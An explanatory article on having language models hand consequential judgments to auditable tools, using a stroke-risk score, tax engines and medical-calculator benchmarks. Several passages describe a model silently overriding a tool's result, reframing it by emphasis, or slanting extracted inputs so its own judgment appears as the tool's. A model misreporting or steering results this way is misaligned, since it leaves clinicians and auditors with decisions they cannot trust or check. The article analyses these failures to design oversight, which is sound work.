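# Routing consequential judgments from language models to auditable specialized tools

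## What it means to leave a judgment to a tool

A large language model is a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and answers in text. Developers also let these models operate other software, such as search engines, databases and calculators. A language model can therefore read the documents, work out what the case needs and write the answer, while a separate component makes the consequential judgment by a fixed procedure. In this arrangement, the language model is the *orchestrating model*, and the separate component is a *specialized tool*, such as a clinical risk score, a bank's credit scorecard or an engine that computes tax.

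A hospital can read a points table line by line, test it on past patients and keep it unchanged for years. It can't do the same with a language model, which calculates with billions of numbers and may word its answer differently from one run to the next. Leaving the judgment to the table is meant to let people check the judgment even though they can't check the model.

### One patient, one tool call

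For example, a 76-year-old woman might have high blood pressure, diabetes and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to clots and strokes. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, lower the risk. Doctors commonly judge who should take them using a points score called CHA2DS2-VASc, named after the risk factors it counts. NICE's *Atrial fibrillation* (2014), a quality indicator for general practices in England, gives the points for each factor. ESC (2024), the European Society of Cardiology's atrial fibrillation guideline, proposes a newer version, CHA2DS2-VA, that leaves out sex as a risk factor.

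| Risk factor | CHA2DS2-VASc | CHA2DS2-VA | Does she have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 1 | No |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 | 2 | No |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 1 | No |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Her total | 5 | 4 | |

Suppose her doctor asks a language model whether she needs an anticoagulant, and the hospital has connected the model to a small program that computes CHA2DS2-VASc. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides such an exchange into five steps. In her case they look like this:

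1. The hospital's application sends the model the doctor's question, her notes and a description of the tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, which is the name of the tool plus a value for each input: age 76, female, high blood pressure yes, diabetes yes, everything else no.
3. The application runs the program on those values. The program adds 2, 1, 1 and 1 and returns 5.
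4. The application sends the 5 back to the model, along with everything that came before.
5. The model writes the advice. Her score is 5, and NICE's *Quality statement 1* has clinicians offer anticoagulation at 2 or above, so the doctor should offer it.

Turning the notes into input values, the work behind step 2, is *extraction*.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the program. The model sees the program's description and its result, but not how it works inside. This matters for step 5. If the program returns only the number 5, any sentence that breaks the 5 into its parts is the model's own reconstruction. For a famous score like this one, the reconstruction will often be right, because the points table was in the model's training data. The model can produce an equally fluent breakdown for a bank's private scorecard,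 even though it has never been trained on that table.

The version of the score matters too. ESC gives several reasons for dropping sex: it modifies stroke risk depending on age and is not a risk factor in itself, it complicates practice, and the older score leaves out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones. The change makes no practical difference for the woman of 76, since 4 and 5 are both well over 2. But a woman of 60 whose only risk factor is high blood pressure scores 2 on the older version, where NICE's rule is to offer treatment, and 1 on the newer one, where ESC advises doctors to *consider* it. Both programs have worked correctly, and a record that holds only a number and a piece of advice doesn't show why their results differ, so it has to name the version. The older version is unlikely to disappear soon: NICE's indicator still used it in a 2025 copy, and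 American quality measures from August 2026, as summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, accept it alongside other validated scores.

The percentages that often accompany such a score can mislead in a similar way. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* (van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2017) reprints the yearly risks from the 2010 study that introduced CHA2DS2-VASc. A score of 5 went with a risk of 3.9%, adjusted for aspirin use and based on three events among 95 people. A score of 3 went with a higher risk, 4.7%, almost certainly by chance because the numbers were small. *Risk of Ischemic Stroke after Intracranial Hemorrhage in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* reports a stroke rate of 3.4% among 333,784 patients with a score of 5 and no earlier brain haemorrhage, and its rates rise with each additional point. If the tool returns points and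 the model adds a percentage, the model has chosen a source, and the doctor should be able to see which one.

### Four ways to divide the work

The exchange above is one arrangement among several, and they differ a good deal in how much they leave to the model.

In the most flexible arrangement, the model chooses a tool, calls it and explains the result. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to build such systems for doctors. They write that "the LLM does not itself issue predictions". One system calls QRisk3, the score that British guidelines recommend for estimating a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Another calls a score that the researchers produced by machine learning, and a third calls CHA2DS2-VASc. The model gets a short description of what each tool does, when to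 use it, and its inputs and outputs. The model then alternates between reasoning in words and calling tools until it has an answer.

In Imrie and colleagues' sample conversation about John, a 56-year-old, the model calls QRisk3 and reports a risk of 13.3%. When asked about one of the risk factors, corticosteroid use, it draws on the paper that introduced QRisk3. When asked what to do, it draws on the NICE guideline. When the doctor asks what would happen if John's systolic blood pressure fell to 110, the model calls QRisk3 again with only that value changed and reports 8.9%. The conversation mixes computed numbers with summaries of documents, and the model's general knowledge can enter as well. Imrie and colleagues added a "source" function that shows whether the model used a tool or document, which one, and with what input. On their test questions, the systems did far better than the same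 models without tools. However, the researchers had not yet tried the systems with practising clinicians, and they say their questions did not test how the systems handle poorly posed requests.

In a stricter design, the model only extracts the inputs, and ordinary code computes the result. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, tested pipelines like this at a German heart centre. Language models extracted the relevant facts from routine clinical reports, and fixed code used them to calculate CHA2DS2-VASc and two other scores, one for bleeding risk and one for the risk of heart surgery. The model cannot override the result because its part ends before the code computes the score.

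The model can also do its work before any patient arrives, by turning the ESC guideline into a program of a dozen lines. The program adds two points for age 75 or over, one for diabetes and so on, then returns "recommend" for a total of 2 or more and "consider" for 1. Cardiologists review and correct the code, then install it. After that, the program handles each patient without a language model. However, it only accepts structured inputs, such as ages and diagnosis codes, so it can't use a letter from a specialist.

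The order can also be reversed, so that the model decides and a tool checks. For the woman of 76, the model might read the notes and draft "no anticoagulant needed". A program then computes her score as 5, which conflicts with the draft, and sends the case to a doctor. The protection this gives depends on where the program gets its inputs. If the same model supplied them and had missed her diabetes and her blood pressure, the draft and the check would both reflect that mistake.

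These designs can also split a single judgment between a tool and the model. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) separates risk assessment into extracting the data, computing the score and applying the guideline's thresholds to the score. A system may compute the score with code but leave the thresholds to the model. It is then true that "the score is computed by a validated tool", but the model still decides whether a score of 5 means "offer treatment".

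### Interpretable and validated

People often call a tool "transparent" or "trusted" when they mean one of two different properties. A tool is *interpretable* if a person can follow its whole calculation, as anyone can with the table above. It is *validated* if someone has checked its results against real outcomes or an authoritative standard.

A tool can be interpretable without being validated, or the reverse. A hospital ward's new points table may be easy to follow before anyone has tested whether it predicts anything, and researchers can test a machine-learned score on thousands of patients without anyone being able to follow how it combines its inputs. Imrie and colleagues connected a machine-learned score of this kind to their system, so they also let the model call SHAP, a method that produces an *attribution*, which is a list of how much each input raised or lowered a prediction.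 For a patient they call Alice, whose risk was 4.2%, the attribution showed that age and family history were the main factors raising her risk, while being a woman, not smoking and having low levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, lowered it. This summary is useful, but it leaves out most of the calculation. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use tools that are interpretable to begin with.

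Validation comes in degrees. The usual measure for a risk score is the c-statistic, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event (or has it sooner) had the higher score. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. When van Doorn and colleagues tested CHA2DS2-VASc on 2,363 Dutch patients, its c-statistic for death from any cause was about 0.68. ESC calls the predictive value of the available stroke scores "generally modest" and finds a lack of trial evidence that using them improves care. So a reader who is told that "the tool made the decision" still has to ask how good the tool is.

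### Where the model keeps its discretion

Even when a tool computes the result, the orchestrating model can affect the outcome at four points.

In Imrie and colleagues' system, the model decides which tools to use, if any. It may well skip the CHA2DS2-VASc tool and add up the points itself, since GPT-4o on its own had learnt the score and often, though not always, applied it correctly. Developers can limit this choice. Anthropic's *Define tools* covers ways to control when the model calls a tool, and a hospital can choose in advance which version of the score the tool uses by offering only that one.

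Extracting "High blood pressure: yes" from the notes requires choosing a definition. ESC counts anyone currently being treated for it, while the Dutch researchers' reference definition was repeated systolic readings of 140 or more. A patient whose tablets work well could be a yes under the first definition and a no under the second.

This difficulty predates language models. The Dutch team computed each patient's score twice, once from the diagnosis codes in the practice's computer and once after reading the complete file by hand. The share of patients with heart failure was 28.1% according to the codes and 18.3% according to the files. The codes gave the right total for between 41% and 85% of patients, depending on the score. Yet the c-statistic was almost the same, at 0.685 with the codes and 0.682 with the checked data. Errors that barely change this population-wide measure still give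 individual patients the wrong score, which matters most for a patient one point from the threshold. Some inputs, such as age and sex, need no extraction because the hospital's software already has them. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their own code already has.

When the program returns 5, the model may still write something else. An *override* happens when the model replaces the tool's value or decision with its own. It is a *silent override* if the model neither mentions the change nor supports it with a new tool call. The opposite failure is *adoption of a wrong result*, as when a bug makes the program return 1 for the woman of 76 and the model reports that 1. Some papers also use "override" for this second failure when the model knew the right answer. This is confusing because reducing one failure can increase the other. For example, a model that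 always defers to the tool will never override it, but will adopt all of its errors.

A model is sometimes right to override the score. The ESC recommends anticoagulation, regardless of score, for every patient with atrial fibrillation and cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. A 50-year-old man with both conditions and no other risk factor scores 0. A model that finds the amyloidosis diagnosis in his notes and overrides the score is following the guideline, and the doctor needs to see that it has overridden the score.

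*Explanation.* In *reframing*, the model reports the result but alters its meaning by emphasis, omission or interpretation. For example, it may report the score of 5 but add that it is "mainly due to her sex", which accounts for one of the five points, or call the score "only slightly raised".

The arrangements leave different amounts of this discretion in place while a case is being handled:

| Arrangement | Choice of tool | Extraction | Use of the result | Explanation |
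|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the tool and explains | Model, unless developers fix it | Model | Model | Model |
| Model extracts, code decides | Fixed | Model | Code | Code, unless a model writes it up |
| Model writes the rules in advance | Fixed | Existing records or staff | Code | Code or staff |
| Model decides, tool checks | Fixed for the check | Model, or a separate source for the check | Model, unless a failed check blocks it | Model |

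### What the evidence has to answer

Whether these arrangements work as people hope depends on three questions. One is *faithfulness to the tool output*, or whether the model's account of the tool's result and the reasons for it matches what the tool computed. A reader who sees "5, mainly because of her age" cannot tell from that sentence alone whether it does.

Another question, about override, is how often the tool's result settles the outcome and whether the model says so when it doesn't. The evidence must include both cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, since neither kind alone can show whether a model distinguishes between them.

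The last concerns *auditability*, which is how far an outsider can establish from the record how a decision was reached and whether it was right. Ahuja (2026) asks for something close to this in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, a scheme for grading documents that language models draft for bankers. Under the scheme, a human should be able to verify the output and reproduce the process behind it, which requires access to the inputs, the calculations and the calls to the model. For the woman of 76, the *audit record* would hold her notes, the seven values the model took from them, the version of the score used, the result of 5, the text the doctor saw and what the doctor decided. If the hospital stores everything except the notes, an outsider can repeat the addition but can't check the values that went into it, such as whether she has diabetes.

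## What the arrangement can guarantee in principle

The reasons for leaving a judgment to a tool are easiest to examine in symbols. Call the decision *d*, the specialized tool *C* and the set of extracted input values *m*. If the tool alone settles the matter, then

*d* = *C*(*m*)

For the 76-year-old woman, *m* is the seven values the model took from her notes, *C* is the points table and the threshold of 2, and *d* is "offer an anticoagulant".

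The equation is true only if nothing after the tool can change the result. A hospital can arrange this by having ordinary code read the tool's output and enter the decision in the record. If the doctor instead acts on a paragraph that the model wrote after seeing both the tool's result and the notes, the equation is false because the decision also depends on the model, even if the model repeats the tool's result in 999 cases out of 1,000.

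When the equation is true, anyone who has the stored inputs and the right version of the program can *replay* the decision, meaning run it again and get the same answer. The hospital can also test the tool on its own. CHA2DS2-VASc takes five yes-or-no inputs, one of three age bands and one of two sexes, so there are only 2⁵ × 3 × 2 = 192 possible combinations of inputs. A tester can check all 192 answers against the guideline, and the check remains valid when the hospital replaces its language model with a newer one. If the tool is interpretable, its reasons are also exact, so anyone can see that without diabetes the woman would score 4 and get the same advice. If the tool is validated but nobody can follow how it works, replay and testing are still possible, but people can find out what would change the answer only by altering the inputs and running it again.

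None of this ensures that the inputs are true or that the tool suits the case. If the model misses her diabetes and high blood pressure, the program correctly computes 3 from the inputs it was given, but her actual score is 5. CHA2DS2-VASc has no input for atrial fibrillation itself, so the program would also return 5 for a woman with the same age and conditions but a normal heartbeat. The model's explanation isn't guaranteed either, since the model can write anything next to a correct 5.

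*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) claims, more modestly, that separating the decision from the model lets engineers tell which part failed. Sun had small language models schedule meetings from requests that might lack a date, start time, duration or attendees. In one version, the model decided in a single step whether to ask a question or create the event. In the other, a model only judged whether the details were complete, and a fixed rule chose what to do. When all four details were missing, the single-step version succeeded in 10% of runs, and the version with the fixed rule succeeded in 100%.

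When Sun repeated the test with another model, LLaMA 3, the version with the rule succeeded in only 75% of runs with one missing detail. In most of the failures, the model had correctly identified the duration as missing and the rule had correctly triggered a question, but the step that wrote the question produced one about something already in the request. When Sun restricted that step to missing details and changed nothing else, the success rate rose to 100%. Deciding whether to ask a question is very different from deciding on treatment, and there were only ten runs per scenario. Still, a developer with only the single-step version would have had no separate question-writing step to inspect and correct.

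### Seven inputs at 98%

Suppose the model extracts each of the seven inputs correctly with probability 0.98, and errors are independent. The chance that all seven are correct is 0.98⁷, or about 87%. If the model also reports the tool's result faithfully in 95% of cases, only about 82% of patients (0.98⁷ × 0.95) get an accurately described result based on correct inputs, even though the tool makes no mistakes.

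Independent errors are close to the worst case. If a missing letter causes errors in several inputs at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer patients, and the share of patients with all seven inputs correct could be as high as 98%. The lowest possible share is 86%, which occurs if no patient has more than one error. To raise the share to 99% with independent errors, the model would have to extract each input correctly about 99.86% of the time, or make one error in roughly 700 values.

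Wrong inputs don't always produce wrong decisions. No single error can bring the woman of 76 below a score of 3, so her advice stays the same. If the model misses high blood pressure in the woman of 60 who has no other condition, her score drops from 2 to 1 and her advice changes. The 87% measures only correct inputs, so a hospital needs to know how many of its patients are near the threshold before it can draw any conclusions about decisions.

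Forms with more inputs are more likely to contain an error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a similar calculation for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if the people who type them in make errors at a rate of 1%, more than half of the forms will contain at least one. With exactly 130 inputs and independent errors, the share is about 73%. With three inputs and the same error rate, it would be about 3%.

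### The case for tools that people can read

Rudin argues more broadly that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start, instead of using a second model to explain a *black box*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common belief, an interpretable model need not be less accurate, at least for data in which each column has a plain meaning, such as age or number of arrests. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted arrests within two years about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences, and no arrest for everyone else. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms'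 performance differed by at most 1% on any one set of data. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

Rudin objects that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. An explanation can also match the black box's answers while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula that includes race can approximate a score that doesn't.

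Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the deployer, who would have to show that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely be used. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of expert time and computation to build, and that companies can't easily make money from a model as simple as three rules.

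The main reply is that if a hospital picks a less accurate tool because its staff can read it, it will harm some patients who would have done better with the black box. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. By the same reasoning, patients need evidence that a tool is accurate. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge that preferring interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that the benefit to patients also depends on how doctors and patients interpret the output, so preferring accurate black boxes can do harm too.

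Other critics argue that a partly wrong explanation can still be useful. Sullivan, in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely learn from idealizations, which are deliberate distortions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can help people understand how a black box behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

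For a tool that a language model calls, Rudin's position is strongest when the inputs are a short list of named values, because simple models tend to be about as accurate as complex ones on such data. It is weaker when the inputs are X-rays, where a hospital may reasonably choose a validated black box. The hospital can still replay and test the tool's outputs, but it can't get the exact reasons for them.

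### Formulas against experts

Being able to inspect a tool has little value if the tool makes worse decisions than the expert it replaces. Researchers have compared formulas with expert judgment for about a century, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews their findings.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came up for parole in Illinois, giving one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the points with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. Their predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the points. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the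 points. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that formulas were rarely worse than experts and often better. Later reviews had similar results. In the 136 comparisons reviewed by Grove and colleagues (2000), the formula was substantially more accurate in 46%, the two were similarly accurate in 48%, and the experts were substantially more accurate in fewer than 6%.

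Recht argues that this result is almost built into the scoring. Suppose 100 parolees have identical recorded data and 30 of them reoffend. A method that uses only those data has to give all 100 the same probability, *p*. A common way to grade predictions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the prediction and what happened (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), so lower is better. The group's average is

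0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.3)²

which is lowest when *p* is 0.3, the group's own rate. A table of past rates supplies roughly that number. An expert who says 50% for these men averages 0.25, and one who says 0% averages 0.30. So the table will be very hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past, everyone works from the same data, and only averages count.

These studies compared formulas with people. A language model that advises straight from the notes is like Meehl's clinician in that nobody can write down its rule, but it is also partly like a formula, because it is a computer program trained on past records. The century of evidence is therefore a reason to expect a good score to perform comparably to an unaided model, though each hospital would still have to measure this. Recht distinguishes rules based on past frequencies from rules such as eligibility for a tax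 credit, where the law sets the threshold. A tax engine applies the second kind of rule, so the correct answer is whatever the law prescribes and no prediction is involved.

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl also gave the best argument for departing from a formula. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero, but the table doesn't include injuries, so it still gives 90%. The proof above doesn't apply here because the expert has information that the formula lacks.

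Language models will often be in this position, since they may read the whole file while the tool gets only seven values. The man with cardiac amyloidosis and a score of 0 is a broken-leg case in Meehl's sense. Such cases are easier to spot when the tool is interpretable. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. If the calculation were public, they could see it at once.

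Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make too many exceptions, and so spoil more conclusions than they correct. Meehl's remedy was to track how often a clinician has been right when calling a case an exception, and to ignore the objection if the formula has done better.

For a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them correct the tool's errors. Suppose the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the model reverses it in 60. If the tool was wrong in 40 of those 60, the number of correct decisions rises to 920, but if it was wrong in only 20, the number falls to 880. If the model chose its overrides at random, on average one in ten would correct an error. The break-even point moves if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other,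 as when a missed stroke risk is worse than an unnecessary drug.

A hospital can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Does replaying the tool reproduce the decision? | Can the model act on a broken leg? | What does the hospital have to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | Yes | No | Extraction and the tool |
| Override with a recorded reason | Yes, except in marked cases | Yes | Extraction, the tool and the marked cases |
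| Override freely | Not reliably | Yes | The whole system, again after every change |

Under a policy of *never override*, the hospital can still build known exceptions into the tool. If the program includes a question about amyloidosis and refers patients who have it to a cardiologist, nobody needs to override it for them. The policy fails on exceptions that nobody thought of. It suits a tax engine, where the model should not substitute its own view of what someone owes, and a person can deal with unusual cases.

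With recorded reasons, the hospital can count how often each kind of exception was right, as Meehl asked. A reason that keeps proving right can become a new input. But the model writes the reasons, and it may give a plausible one that had little to do with the override. The hospital can guard against this by accepting only reasons that point to a fact someone can look up, such as a dated diagnosis. Counting is also difficult because, if a patient gets the drug and has no stroke, nobody knows whether she would have had one without it.

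Letting the model override the tool freely uses everything the model knows, and it could be the most accurate policy if the model chose its exceptions well. The hospital could not easily find out whether it did, because testing the tool would no longer test the final decisions. Researchers have measured how often models depart from a tool's result, and a hospital would need such figures for its own system. For a clinical score, requiring the model to record its reasons for each override seems better.

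Ahuja's maxim for banks is "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". This lets a person override the tool, but the bank still needs to keep count of how those overrides turn out, because human judgment can be less accurate than a formula, as Meehl found with clinicians.

### What a fixed formula misses

Many judgments have no adequate formula. Meehl himself restricted his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought that open-ended ones needed expertise. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke, but whether a frail woman should take an anticoagulant also depends on her falls, her other medicines and what she wants. If the hospital insists on a number anyway, it may get a precise answer to a related but different question. Recht warns that turning every decision into a statistical one removes the discretion of doctors and judges, who often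 consider benefits that are missing from the data.

A formula also needs values, and someone has to decide what they are. If *x* is the patient's file and *E* is the extraction, then *m* = *E*(*x*) and the full equation is *d* = *C*(*E*(*x*)). Whoever controls *E* has a good deal of control over *d*. For a 60-year-old woman with one borderline blood-pressure reading, a model inclined towards treatment can record "high blood pressure: yes", and the program will return 2. The judgment then appears in the record as the tool's, although the model made it. An interpretable tool makes this easier, since the published points show which value to change. Experimenters have edited such inputs to measure how often decisions bypass them, and others have counted extraction errors in hospital records.

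Finally, a fixed tool can become inaccurate as populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but Recht notes that medical risk assessments can go unrevised for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Replaying a decision won't reveal the problem, because an outdated score gives the same wrong answer every time. The hospital has to keep comparing the tool's results with what happens to patients. When it finds an error, it can correct the tool once for all later patients.

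### When the model explains its own decision

A separate tool appeals to people partly because they believe a language model's explanation of its own decision is worth little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested that belief on 18 models that made decisions without a tool, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Each model read a short description, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, then gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. The researchers picked a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted how the first model would answer the second case, once with its explanation and once without. If the explanation reveals how the model decides, it should improve the predictions. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on health, business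 and ethics, and measured the improvement as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would count as 30%, because the explanation removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, by 11% to 37% on this measure. Plain accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

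Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. About 15% of explanations from the smallest model they list were highly misleading, compared with roughly 6% to 9% from the larger commercial models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

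These results are a reason not to dismiss models' explanations altogether, but they fall far short of what a points table offers. Anyone with the table can predict its answer for every possible patient, which would score 100% on the same measure. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the improvement was 32% with substitutes and 36% with the models' own explanations, and the gap was smaller in the other families. So most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, and only a little from the model's knowledge of itself. A model that explains a tool's result doesn't get even that small benefit, because the calculation happened in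 another program.

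## Benchmarks with and without the tool

Researchers measure what a specialized tool adds by giving a language model the same cases with and without the tool and comparing the number of right answers. The cases usually come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases with an answer key. Most cases are constructed, so a short description of a patient or a taxpayer contains every value the calculation needs.

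Scores are usually higher with the tool, often by a wide margin. But many of the widest margins were measured on models that are now old, and some were measured against answer keys that the tool itself produced.

### Medical calculators

A team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, made OpenMedCalc, a free set of medical calculators for language models to call, and tested it on 48 calculations, from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Their post about the work, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, reports that accuracy rose from 33% to over 95% when LLaMa and GPT models could use the calculators. The team also writes that advanced models got one-third of such calculations wrong, which would mean an accuracy of about 67%. The two figures may refer to different models. If the right starting point is 67%, the gain is about 28 points instead of 62.

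People built those calculators by hand. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to build them instead. The system searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for abstracts that describe risk scores and turned them into 2,164 small programs. Three annotators checked 100 of the programs, half of them the most cited and half picked at random. The logic was correct in 87.6% and the interpretation of the result in 89.0%. The team also ran each of the 100 programs on five sets of patient values, and the results matched hand calculations in 458 of 500 tests (91.6%). In 100 harder tests of ten calculators, which included patients close to a decision boundary, agreement fell to 84.0%.

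Jin and colleagues then tested the whole process on 350 multiple-choice questions, in which the system had to pick a calculator, run it and interpret the result. GPT-4 answered 40.9% correctly when it reasoned step by step without calculators and 87.7% with them. GPT-3.5 improved from 32.1% to 54.6% with calculators, which was higher than GPT-4's score without them.

In *RiskAgent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines. To build MedRisk, a benchmark of 12,352 multiple-choice questions, they had GPT-4o make up patient values for 387 risk calculators from MDCalc, a website that many doctors use, and took the answers from MDCalc's own software. Half the questions ask for a category, such as "high risk", and half ask for a number. RiskAgent, a version of LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a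 model), scored 78.3% on the categories and 76.3% on the numbers. The best unaided model, OpenAI's o1, scored 56.3% and 58.8%.

The team trained RiskAgent specifically to use calculators, but o1 had no such training, so the gap combines the effect of the tool with the effect of the training. Three other agent designs with 8 billion parameters scored only 51% to 54% on the categories and 40% to 48% on the numbers, which suggests that the training accounts for much of RiskAgent's performance.

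### Choosing, extracting and computing

A model that calculates a risk score can choose the wrong calculator, extract the wrong values or add up the points incorrectly. A calculator prevents only the addition errors, so its value depends on how many of the model's errors were in addition.

In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine language models choose a calculator, using 1,009 multiple-choice questions they wrote about 35 calculators. On a subset of 100 questions, the best model, o1, scored 66.0%, and two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (56.7% to 75.3% for o1, 73.5% to 85.0% for the humans). Comprehension failures accounted for 49.3% of the best models' errors and poor knowledge of the calculators for only 7.1%, so fuller descriptions of each calculator would probably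 have helped little.

In Jin and colleagues' system, accuracy in choosing a calculator also depended on the model. GPT-4 picked the right one on the first try for 82.3% of questions, an ordinary search program for 72.3%, and GPT-3.5 for 66.3%.

Differences in the tool's benefit across kinds of input reveal extraction errors. Liu and colleagues also tested their system on MedCalc-Bench, another team's set of medical calculations. With GPT-4o as the model, their tools raised accuracy from 47.5% to 95.0% on drug doses, from 82.5% to 97.1% on physical measures, and from 32.5% to only 52.9% on risk scores. Accuracy on risk scores probably stayed lower because they require the model to decide whether each listed condition applies, while a dose needs only a few numbers that the model can copy. The small version of RiskAgent scored 27.3% on all of MedCalc-Bench, better than plain LLaMA-3's 16.4%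 but far below the 76% to 78% it reached on its own developers' benchmark.

Real notes add the problem of missing values. Jin and colleagues ran their system on 698 notes from Yale's emergency department, using 16 calculators that doctors had selected. For each calculator, two doctors reviewed the five patients the system ranked as most at risk. When the calculator at least partly suited the patient, the doctors rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. The system did worst on the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event, and on a rule about neck injuries. In both, the model made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes.

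Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured how much a fixed program's results depend on the input it gets from a language model. In their system MedDEx, published in October 2026, the model reads a lung cancer patient's record, and an ordinary program follows the treatment guideline to place the patient in one of nine treatment scenarios. When the model filled in a structured form and the program worked out the cancer's stage (how far it had spread), the program's scenario matched the one in the doctors' treatment plan for 67.0% of patients. When the program instead applied the same rules to a free-text summary and the model's guess at the stage, the scenarios matched for 24.7%.

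They also tested the last step alone by giving the program and a model identical patient data with the correct stage. The program matched the doctors' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model matched them in 38.3% when given only a list of scenarios, 59.5% when given the guideline's rules, 58.3% when asked to reason step by step, and 35.4% when nine worked examples were added. The gap was widest for patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, at 86.8% for the program and 52.1% for the best prompt.

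These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. It is still relevant to a hospital that can't send notes to an outside company and has to run a small model itself.

The program also helped very little where the guideline narrowed the options but left the model to choose among several. On a different benchmark of 7,747 questions, Lu and colleagues' system scored 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the best method that left everything to the model.

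### Tax cases as logic programs

A system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong can be worth more than one with a higher score. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compares systems by putting prices on wrong answers and refusals. It uses SARA, a set of invented cases based on nine sections of the American tax code. In 100 of the cases, the question is how much tax someone owes. SARA's makers edited the sections to remove ambiguities, then translated them and the cases into Prolog, a programming language in which people write rules and facts and the computer derives what follows from them.

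Jurayj and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work. The model can read the statutes and the case and calculate the tax itself. It can write a Prolog program that contains both the rules and the facts, which ordinary software then runs. Or it can write only the facts and rely on rules that people have already translated into Prolog. If a program fails or runs for more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer and leaves the case to a tax professional.

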